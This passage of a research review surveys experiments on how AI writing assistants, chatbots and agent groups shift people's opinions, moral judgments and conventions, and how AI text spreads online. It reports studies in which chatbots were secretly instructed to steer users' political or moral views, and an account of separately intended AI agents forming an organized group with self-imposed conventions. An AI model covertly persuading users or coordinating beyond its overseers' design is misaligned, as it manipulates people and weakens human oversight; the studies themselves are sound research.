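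They also tested ways to fix the problem, with mostly discouraging results. In one study, with 669 new writers, some received specific warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. In another study, with 769 writers, telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

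One method did work. It generated several paragraphs and used trained models to pick the one that readers would see as closest to the writer's own position, which cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also made them seem less clear and less confident. Writers liked seeming confident and disliked seeming extreme, but readers who perceive one tend to perceive the other. A company that fixed the distortion might therefore lose users to one that didn't.

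Along with these distortions, readers trusted AI-assisted authors more and were persuaded more by their paragraphs. In a game with real money, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, and they entrusted 1.6 pence more to AI-assisted authors. Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that most changed how the writer came across, and not significant for those that changed it least. Röttger and colleagues measured only the immediate effects.

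### Open argument and quiet influence

The largest effects come from experiments in which an AI system openly argues with someone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. For most conversations, participants were randomly assigned to discuss a UK policy with an AI system or a human persuader, or to have a neutral chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement with their side by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

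This advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems write. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had by then received extra coaching. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

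An AI system can make 37 claims only if the user keeps reading, and these participants were paid to talk for around 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the subject themselves. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

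Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, the hidden persuasion would swing the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would swing it by 21 points.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities to raise it. Even among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was only about 0.07, perhaps because a few sentences in a conversation about something else are easy to ignore. People in the hidden-persuasion group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using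 it.

Another test by Velez and colleagues helps to explain why a hidden bias had so little effect here but a clear effect on people writing about social media. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well when a person is already writing or talking about the subject, but it works badly when the chatbot has to bring the subject up.

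This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, especially since outsiders could detect one by checking a chatbot's answers, but it is less reassuring about a chatbot's defaults. A user may go months without mentioning basic income, while every answer reflects the model's usual phrasing and the way it organizes paragraphs. Velez and colleagues did not test that kind of influence, because they changed only what the chatbot did about one issue.

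### Moral advice

Moral questions are closer to norms than opinions about social media are, and the quality of the argument may matter less for them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people faced a moral dilemma and received advice from ChatGPT, which may recommend either course more or less arbitrarily. The advice influenced their judgement whether or not it came with reasons. The paper concludes that people follow such advice because they face a dilemma, not because the chatbot can argue. Someone stuck between two bad options may welcome anything that decides between them. If so, a chatbot could influence moral judgement through deference rather than persuasion, as the externalist argument describes.

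*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the original rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

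The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness, though the increase is based on only 26 people. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed less, and less consistently.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, since the cases in them started with an average rating of about 5.6, already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, their measure combining both directions showed a much smaller effect than the separate results suggest, and new ratings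 of four cases are weak evidence of new "moral values".

### How long the effects last

A few of these experimenters contacted their participants again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also included a follow-up with its participants, UK adults who had discussed political issues with language models for nine minutes on average.

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Interval |
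|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues: chatbot arguing for leniency | Ratings fell by 0.5 points out of 9 | 0.7 points | 2 weeks |
| Velez and colleagues: slanted discussion of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 | 3 weeks |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: political conversation | Full effect | 36–42% of it | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: charity appeal | 21p more given from a £1 bonus | None detectable | About 4.5 months |
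| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy conversation | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |

The effects mostly shrink with time. The exception is the smallest experiment, and even its control ratings fell by 0.2 points over the two weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single conversation can have a small effect that lasts for most of a year.

Using an assistant every day might renew the effect before it fades. Velez and colleagues looked for such a build-up in weekly surveys and found no clear sign of it, though the average participant received very little persuasion. A more direct test would be to run the biased-autocomplete experiment for months on people who write with the tool daily, but nobody has done this yet.

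Fading attitudes don't rule out lasting effects on institutions, since a teacher could write a passing preference into the rubric before it fades.

### From one person's attitude to a norm

Norms depend on what people expect of one another, so even a permanent change in what Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought about social media would not be a change in a norm. If everyone in a town privately came to think that phones at dinner were fine, each person might still put their phone away because they thought the others minded.

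Most of the experiments on writing and persuasion asked people only for their own opinion. Measuring a norm requires asking what they think most people consider right. For example, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants whether an action in an economic game was socially appropriate, defined as behaviour that "most people agree" is correct or ethical.

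*Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) comes closest to showing that AI can change such expectations. People who had read AI-generated advice encouraging dishonesty gave higher scores than a baseline group for how common dishonesty was (75 on average, against 66) and how much others approved of it (34 against 25). These measures correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. AI-generated advice encouraging honesty did not significantly change how much people thought others approved of dishonesty.

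AI-generated text can change what a reader believes about other people. But this is one reader's belief, measured just after reading, and many people would have to share it for it to become a norm.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over a longer period of chatbot use and asked about norms for using chatbots. By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and especially to share intimate information with them. The change was in what participants themselves considered acceptable, not in what they thought others expected. Because this result compares the same people before and after, it is weaker evidence of cause than a difference between randomly assigned groups. The randomized part of the study compared kinds of personalization, and personalized chatbots did not make people more accepting. Their users ended up slightly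 less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the control group.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) measured expectations inside groups in a cooperation game, and *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) measured them in a pilot with 29 people and groups of AI agents. Researchers who study writing assistants could borrow questions from these studies and ask participants, after the task, what share of other people think social media is good for society and whether others would disapprove of someone who said so. They could then show the finished posts to new readers and ask them the same questions. If the readers' answers also followed the assistant's bias, the effect would have spread to people who had never used the assistant.

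## Experiments on groups: mixed and all-AI

A convention is shared by a group, so experiments that test people one at a time, as most of those on writing assistants do, cannot show one forming. To see one form, researchers reward several participants for matching one another, then look at what the group settles on and whose idea it was. Some groups mix people and AI agents, and others contain only agents.

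### A description game

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of agents in a group to see how it affected the convention that the group formed. Each group had 24 players, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made up of flat geometric pieces. The game had 40 rounds, and each round went like this:

1. The experimenters' website paired the players at random.
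2. Each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure, without seeing the partner's.
3. Both partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning.
4. People gained up to 2 yuan or lost up to 1, depending on the score, and everyone moved on to a new partner.

There was no single correct description, so two partners could score well by both calling the figure a sitting rabbit or both calling it a triangle above a square, much as Lewis's two friends could dine at either restaurant. People knew that a partner might be an AI system, but not how many agents were playing. The agents ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen language model that can interpret images.

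Chen and colleagues measured consensus strength as the average similarity between all players' descriptions in the last round. A score of 1 would mean everyone wrote the same thing.

| Share of agents | People and agents | Consensus strength | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | 23.1% lower |
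| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher |

The group with three agents agreed more than the group with none, the two groups in the middle agreed much less, and the group with 18 agents agreed strongly again. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. They measured how far people had moved towards the agents' first-round descriptions by the end, and how far agents had moved towards the people's. The three agents moved further than the people in their group, although three is too few for a reliable comparison. In the other mixed groups, people moved further than agents. On this reading, a few agents join a human consensus, a large majority of agents draws people into theirs, and in between neither side adapts enough for the group to agree.

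The agents' influence came from two habits. They described the figure in similar ways from the first round, before they had interacted, presumably because they were copies of one model. They also changed their wording less from round to round, while people borrowed more from their partners early on. The similarity between the agents' descriptions is the kind of correlation that Liapis and Panagopoulos expect when many people rely on the same few models, except that here the copies were players themselves.

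The recovery at 75% is partly due to the number of agents. With 18 agents among 24 players, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and the agents were alike to begin with. The consensus score would therefore have been fairly high even if the six people had ignored the agents.

### Words and concepts

The experiment is unusual because it separates the words a group adopts from the concepts behind them. For example, a player could borrow an agent's word "asymmetrical" and still see a rabbit.

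Chen and colleagues traced the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds by checking who had used each of them in the three rounds after it first came up, then adjusting for the number of people and agents. A score of 0 means that only people used the surviving words early on, 1 means that only agents did, and 0.5 means that the average agent used them as much as the average person. For concepts, software clustered the descriptions by the objects, properties and actions they mentioned, and the researchers scored the clusters in the same way.

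In the group that was one-third agents, the agents scored 0.607 for words but only about 0.36 for concepts, so they had supplied more than their share of the words and less than their share of the concepts. In the group that was half agents, they scored higher for concepts than for words. In the group that was 75% agents, they scored roughly 0.79 for words and 1 for concepts, which means that no person had used any of the surviving concept clusters when it was new.

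Chen and colleagues interpret 0.607 as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, which overstates the agents' share. The figure is adjusted for the numbers of agents and people, so it means that an agent used the surviving words early on about one and a half times as much as a person did. People outnumbered agents two to one in that group, so they probably still accounted for slightly more than half of the early uses of those words.

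They also conclude that agents shape vocabulary first and concepts later. But they inferred this order by comparing groups with different shares of agents, not by observing one group adopt the agents' words and then, some rounds later, their way of seeing the figure. The result does show that a group can adopt many of the agents' words without adopting their concepts.

### From rabbits to triangles

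The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents agreed about equally strongly, but on very different things. Words such as "rabbit" and "sit" dominated the first group's final descriptions, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" dominated the second's. A language model rated each description from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

| Quality | 12.5% agents | 75% agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the figure to something in the real world | 0.80 | 0.05 |
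| Treats the figure as a whole, not as a set of parts | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describes an action or scene | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The agents' own style can't entirely explain the second group's average, although agents wrote three-quarters of the descriptions. If the six people had kept using comparisons as often as players in the first group did, the average would have been at least 0.2, but it was 0.05. Most of the six must have stopped using comparisons such as the rabbit.

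Chen and colleagues regard the geometric descriptions as worse because they think a short label such as "the rabbit" is easier to remember and for newcomers to pick up. This is plausible, and earlier research on conversation supports it, but they did not test it with newcomers. Their claim that the geometric descriptions also contain less information is weaker, because it rests on a difference between 5.42 and 5.32 ideas per ten words. The geometric descriptions might well be more useful to someone who had to rebuild the figure from its pieces.

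### Stubborn, adaptive and weaker agents

An agent's influence also depended on how its developers had set it up. Chen and colleagues ran three more groups in which one-third of the members were agents. In one group, the agents had instructions to imitate their partners' wording, and in another, to keep their own wording as stable as possible. The third group used a smaller and weaker Qwen model. The last column of the table divides the agents' score for concepts by their score for words, so a number above 1 means they had more influence over concepts than over words.

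| Agents | Consensus strength | Concepts relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents had more influence over the concepts but left the group more divided. Imitative agents had much less influence over the concepts and did not significantly change how much the group agreed. A developer who sets how stubborn or imitative a meeting agent is could therefore affect whose ideas prevail, and may not realize it.

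The weaker model disturbed the group much less. Chen and colleagues think people found it easier to converge among themselves because the model could not keep its descriptions consistent. As Kennedy and Phillips would expect, the more capable agents had more influence. These agents could not argue for their descriptions, and they did not need to be inventive, since giving similar answers each time was enough to influence the group.

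### Convergence without approval

After the game, people rated how much they agreed with their group's final description. Those in the 75% group agreed less than those in the 12.5% group, although both groups had converged.

People also reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. In the groups with up to 50% agents, they were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI system. In the 75% group, this pattern reversed. Across the groups, suspecting that a partner was AI lowered willingness by about half a point on a five-point scale, while a description close to the group's average raised it. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed to the descriptions that had become central in the group more than they were persuaded by them. They add that a platform that hides which participants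 are AI systems removes people's protective reluctance to adopt AI descriptions.

The ratings can't quite establish that. People guessed a partner's identity from the description itself, so some may have decided a sentence came from AI because they already disliked it. The reversal also depends on just six people.

The ratings also don't show that anybody felt bound by the convention. Someone surrounded by 18 agents earned more by writing about triangles, whatever they thought of such descriptions, and that is enough for a convention in Lewis's sense. The questionnaire included no question about whether people thought others expected such descriptions of them, so it can't show that a social norm had formed. The experiment does show how a group can settle on something that some of its members rather dislike, without anyone arguing for it.

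### One group per condition

The paper's supplement lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people in the five main conditions. Every session had 24 places, so each of these conditions had just one group. With the three extra groups, the experiment had eight groups and 127 people.

The test statistics are consistent with this. For real-world comparisons, Chen and colleagues report a value of 14,389 on a test that counts how often a description from one group outranks a description from the other. The maximum would be 14,400 if each group supplied 120 descriptions (24 players over the last five rounds). The test apparently treated these descriptions as independent observations, though the players had spent 40 rounds copying one another.

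If one class of 24 pupils uses a new textbook, another uses the old one, and the first gets better marks, the cause might be the book, the teacher or the mix of pupils. Testing the same two classes again would not show which. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to a medical trial that had one group per treatment. With that design, researchers can't estimate how much groups differ regardless of treatment, so they can't separate the treatment's effect from the group's.

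The problem is worse in a game about conventions, because the players amplify early accidents. If two or three people happen to write "rabbit" in the first rounds, the word may take over, while a second group of 24 people might have settled on "dancer" or failed to agree. The small p-values that Chen and colleagues report, many below 0.001, suggest that these particular groups differed, but they don't show that the share of agents caused the difference.

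According to *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health*, a comparison needs at least four groups on each side to have any chance of reaching the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In a simple ranking test with three groups on each side, there are 20 ways to divide the six results, so the probability of getting one of the two most extreme divisions by chance is 0.1. With four groups on each side, there are 70 ways, and the probability falls to about 0.03.

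The dip in the middle and the recovery at 75% therefore describe only five groups, and could disappear if someone repeated the experiment. The same goes for the tests of stubborn, imitative and weaker agents.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the use of a single model family. The exact shares at which one pattern gives way to another may differ for other models. A tangram also has no moral or political meaning, which makes the experiment cleaner but leaves open whether people would give up their own description of, say, a protest as easily. The researchers chose the figure partly by how much the agents' model varied in describing it, which gave them some control over how similar the agents' descriptions would be at the start. The human participants were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, so they may have borrowed wording more readily than they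 would in their first language. Using a language model to score the content is less of a worry, because two models from other developers gave the same pattern, as did a measure of word concreteness based on human ratings.

### Other experiments with mixed groups

Another study supports the finding that content changes. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players, who were either students or OpenAI's GPT-5, take turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the partner could pick it out. Analogies made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs and 5% in AI pairs. The study used a different model and many separate pairs, so the preference for geometry is probably not specific to one model or one session.

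Human pairs and AI pairs both formed conventions. By the last of the five blocks of rounds, human pairs chose the right figure 93% of the time, with descriptions of about six words. AI pairs were almost always right but still used about 56 words. Mixed pairs were right only about 70% of the time. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies, its messages became as brief as people's, but mixed pairs still did worse than human ones. This makes it more plausible that people and agents in similar numbers hinder each other, though experiments on pairs can't show the effect of a majority. Reluctance to copy AI also offers little protection to people who can't recognize it, and 59% of the adjusted GPT-5's partners took it for a person.

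Another experiment, by contrast, found less polarization in a group of half people and half AI agents than in an all-human group. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 participants in a grid and passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease between neighbours for eight rounds. They measured polarization by how widely the final statements varied between yes, neutral and no. It was 0.45 in the all-human group and 0.20 in the mixed group.

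Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two groups once, and say that they need repeated runs before drawing conclusions. They ran their all-AI version 21 times with the same model, question and instructions. The average polarization was 0.36, and the reported uncertainty implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. Either of the other two groups' results would have been unremarkable among these runs. If identical agents vary that much, it is hard to conclude anything from one group of people.

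Mixed groups can also do well at a task with a right answer. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, found that groups of people and AI agents did better at a word-guessing game than groups of only people or only agents. The result does not show whose way of describing things would prevail when there is no right answer.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a replicated experiment with 1,155 people. They played a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach much larger rewards. Thirty separate populations each played through five generations, with people in each new generation learning from a player in the one before. In 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines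 that had already found the strategy. People in nine of those populations still used it in the last generation, when no machines were left. Only one of the 15 all-human populations found the strategy.

That is good evidence that people can keep something they learned from a machine, as Liapis and Panagopoulos's account requires. But the strategy spread because it visibly worked: these players could see one another's scores, and 87% of them chose to learn from the highest scorer. A teacher has no such score to show whether "considers multiple perspectives" is better or worse than the phrase it replaced.

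### The naming game

All-AI groups are much cheaper to repeat. Most of the research on them uses the naming game, which scientists had used to study conventions among people and simple simulated agents long before language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
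2. Each agent receives the rules, a shuffled list of ten letters that serve as possible names, and a record of its own last five encounters.
3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

The agents' instructions never mentioned a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Yet in all four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. Populations of 200 did so too. The agents had formed what economists and philosophers call a convention, without central instruction.

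Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one case, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M. In their first encounter, agents picked M 50.8% of the time. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter agents favoured M overall, which made M more likely to produce a match and so more likely to spread.

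A developer who tested this model one agent at a time would have found no bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found the same problem with words that matter more than letters. They recorded how likely each model was to choose a word after every possible recent history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", groups based on two of the models settled on one word and groups based on the other two settled on the other, although single agents hardly differed. Larger populations were also more predictable, and above a certain size they settled on the same word every time.

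Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous, because language models are trained on text that includes research on coordination games. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to several models and asked about them, most identified the type of game and the best move, which was to repeat a successful choice. The agents might simply be reproducing their training data.

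In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models they asked all assumed they were facing a single opponent. An agent that acted on this belief and stuck to its first success would delay agreement in a population, because different pairs succeed with different letters. A memorized script also wouldn't explain why the winning letter varies between models. This is a good answer to the claim that the outcome was scripted, but it doesn't rule out that the agents learned from human writing to go along with others. That possibility matters a great deal to anyone using agents as stand-ins for people, but it matters less here because agents that conform for this reason would still form their own conventions.

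### Overturning a convention

Once a population had settled on one of two names, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. These committed agents had only a limited effect until their share of the population passed a critical level, at which point the whole population switched. In a well-known experiment with people, the critical share was about 25%. Among the agents it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had settled on.

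The threshold also depends on how long researchers wait. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) used much simpler simulated agents and let the committed ones move around. In many of their set-ups, the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. They note that their model covers conventions that spread by imitation, not rules enforced by sanctions. An essay convention that a school enforces by taking off marks may therefore be harder to change than these figures suggest.

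The stubborn agents in Chen and colleagues' game made up a third of their group, more than the 25% that was enough to change the convention in human groups, yet they weakened agreement without producing a clear switch. The experiments differ in that Chen and colleagues' players had no established convention to overturn, and their agents were told to be consistent, not to repeat one fixed phrase for ever. Still, the result is a reason not to apply a threshold from the naming game to meetings and classrooms.

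### Who is connected to whom

In most naming games, any agent can meet any other, but people and real software agents deal mainly with a limited set of contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on different networks, using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded from four models.

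Agreement took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks, but they seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was the choice between "she" and "he" with OpenAI's GPT-4o. "She" won nearly every run when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had only four contacts, "he" won most runs, and all of them in the largest population.

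The position of the committed agents mattered much more. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the typical share needed to overturn a convention was:

- 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions;
- 16% if they were scattered at random;
- 35% if they held the least-connected positions.

A chatbot that millions of people consult resembles a well-connected agent more than a randomly placed one. If people behaved like these simulated agents, a single persistent default in that chatbot could spread widely. That is a large assumption, because the simulated agents remember five encounters, choose between two words and gain only by matching, while people can dislike a word, remember what it meant ten years ago, or ask their friends.

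### Conventions that bind the agents who made them

Agents in the naming game match each other for points, and nothing suggests that they treat the winning letter as an obligation. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) argues that conventions did come to constrain agents in a later incident. In 2026, a large number of AI agents at OpenAI that were intended to work separately came to function as an organized group. According to Grinbaum, the conventions grew out of the agents' interactions and came to constrain even agents that had played no part in starting them.

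Grinbaum calls this structure self-transcendence and compares it to a queue. The people in line create the queue, but each has to respect it as though someone had imposed it from outside. On this account, the agents' collective order had authority because agents cited its requirements as reasons for what they did, although some disobeyed. It lacked legitimacy, and it was not a person anyone could hold responsible.

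This is closer to a social norm than anything in the naming game, because the agents seem to have responded to what others expected of them and not just to what others did. The evidence is weaker than experimental evidence because it comes from the agents' written reasoning, which Grinbaum accepts may not reveal what caused their behaviour. Investigators also used AI systems to search records too large for people to read, and nobody knows how typical the selected exchanges are.

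Grinbaum also distinguishes the order from the stories people tell about it. Journalists soon described the group as a single character with aims and leaders. Grinbaum compares this to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred fallen angels become a band by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The text compresses a gradual process into one scene. Such stories help people understand what happened, but they can lead people to blame "the collective" rather than those who designed and supervised the agents.

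A convention among AI agents doesn't necessarily bind people. Agents follow it because they have to coordinate with other agents, and a person who never deals with them loses nothing by ignoring it. The convention also may not suit people. GPT-5's 56-word descriptions worked almost perfectly between copies of GPT-5, but people did much worse when they played with GPT-5. And people may never learn that the convention exists, and then they can't expect one another to follow it.

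People would have to come into contact with the agents' convention. They might join the same group as the agents and find it easier to go along, as the six people in Chen and colleagues' last group did. Or an institution might make the convention binding even if no person adopted it, as with the 48-hour limit that the insurer's and the hospital's agents settled on.

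## Traces of AI in written and spoken language

In August 2026, about 24% of public webpages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages, going back to 2019, from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web roughly once a month. The share of such pages was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

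Machine-written pages don't show that people have changed how they write or speak, let alone what they mean by their words. If a word that chatbots use often becomes more common, people may have pasted it from a chatbot, picked it up from one, or started using it more for other reasons. Researchers can rarely tell which from the text alone, so each study's conclusions depend heavily on its estimate of how language would have changed without chatbots.

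### The spread of machine-written text

In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, a much lower figure than Visokay and colleagues' estimate. The Pew figure is the share of pages that a detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and a second one, and corrected for AI pages the detectors missed and human pages they wrongly flagged. Pew's choice to sample only English pages can't explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text more often in English than in other languages. Their corrected estimate is probably closer to the truth, though it relies on error rates from test texts that may not resemble the whole web.

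The Pew Research Center's figure was 35% for pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which made up 10% to 15% of each sample.

AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of hair salons, dog walkers and local clubs. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in this outermost group and 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central sites. In the simulated networks of Passaro and colleagues, the best-connected agents had by far the most influence. If the web works similarly, much of its AI text is on the sites that influence people least. However, developers also train new models on these pages.

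Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or altered about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. Growth seemed to have levelled off by then. The later figures for the web suggest that this was at most a pause, though the trends for press releases and webpages may differ.

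Bestvater and colleagues also counted typical features of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and 2026. A set of words including "tapestry" and "pivotal" rose from 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 26 a year later, and was still at 26 in 2026. The share of AI pages kept rising after these words levelled off, so models or their users had presumably moved on to other words. The early 2023 figure is uncertain, because it comes from pages that were only a few months old, and there can't have been many of them.

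### Excess words in research papers

Scientific papers offer a better baseline than the web because millions of them have dates and a fairly stable format. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) covers 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. Its markers of LLM-assisted writing are 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release and that suit any topic, such as "delves", "potential" and even "these".

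For each word, they drew a straight line through its use in 2018–2022 and extended it to 2025. On that trend, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected one, the share of abstracts written with AI must be at least:

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

The division accounts for AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. The result is a minimum because the calculation is based on every AI-assisted abstract containing the word. For a closer estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues looked for texts with at least one word from a larger set, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted text would contain one. In simulations, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

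By December 2025, the new method put the share at 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. Older studies that used only the gap between *q* and *p*, including *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), estimated between 12% and 16% for 2024. The new method gives 52% for full papers in that year. Another approach compares real papers with text that researchers have asked a model to write. Two teams used it on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%. They probably got different results because they used different prompts and models.

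A paper counts toward the 89% even if AI polished only one paragraph, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the biomedical literature AI wrote. In extracts of 255 words, the estimate was 32% for Methods sections and 68% for Discussion sections. Scientists therefore seem to use AI most where they explain what their results mean.

The estimates for 2025 also differed by country, at 37% for papers whose first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country and 72% for the rest. Before ChatGPT, the marker words were far less common in the second group, but by 2025 they were about equally common in both. The convergence that Agarwal and colleagues produced in an experiment seems to be happening in published science too, at least in vocabulary.

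A straight-line projection is reasonable for a year or two but becomes less reliable the further it extends. The method would also count a paper as AI-assisted if its author wrote it without AI but had picked up "delves" from reading other papers. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small compared with direct use of AI, and their estimates roughly match the AI use that researchers report in surveys.

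Newspapers show a similar pattern in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a model complete half-sentences from old news articles and compared its endings with the real ones to find the words it overused. In 24 of the languages, these included a verb meaning "emphasize" or something similar. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 most overused words became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by 15% on average, while the use of words that the model and people had used about equally often fell by 4.5%. Here too, the journalists may have picked up the words or just pasted in AI-generated text.

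### Spontaneous speech

People can't paste text into a conversation, so speech is better evidence than writing that they have adopted a word. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) analysed 737,083 hours of talk from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and used software to remove those that sounded scripted.

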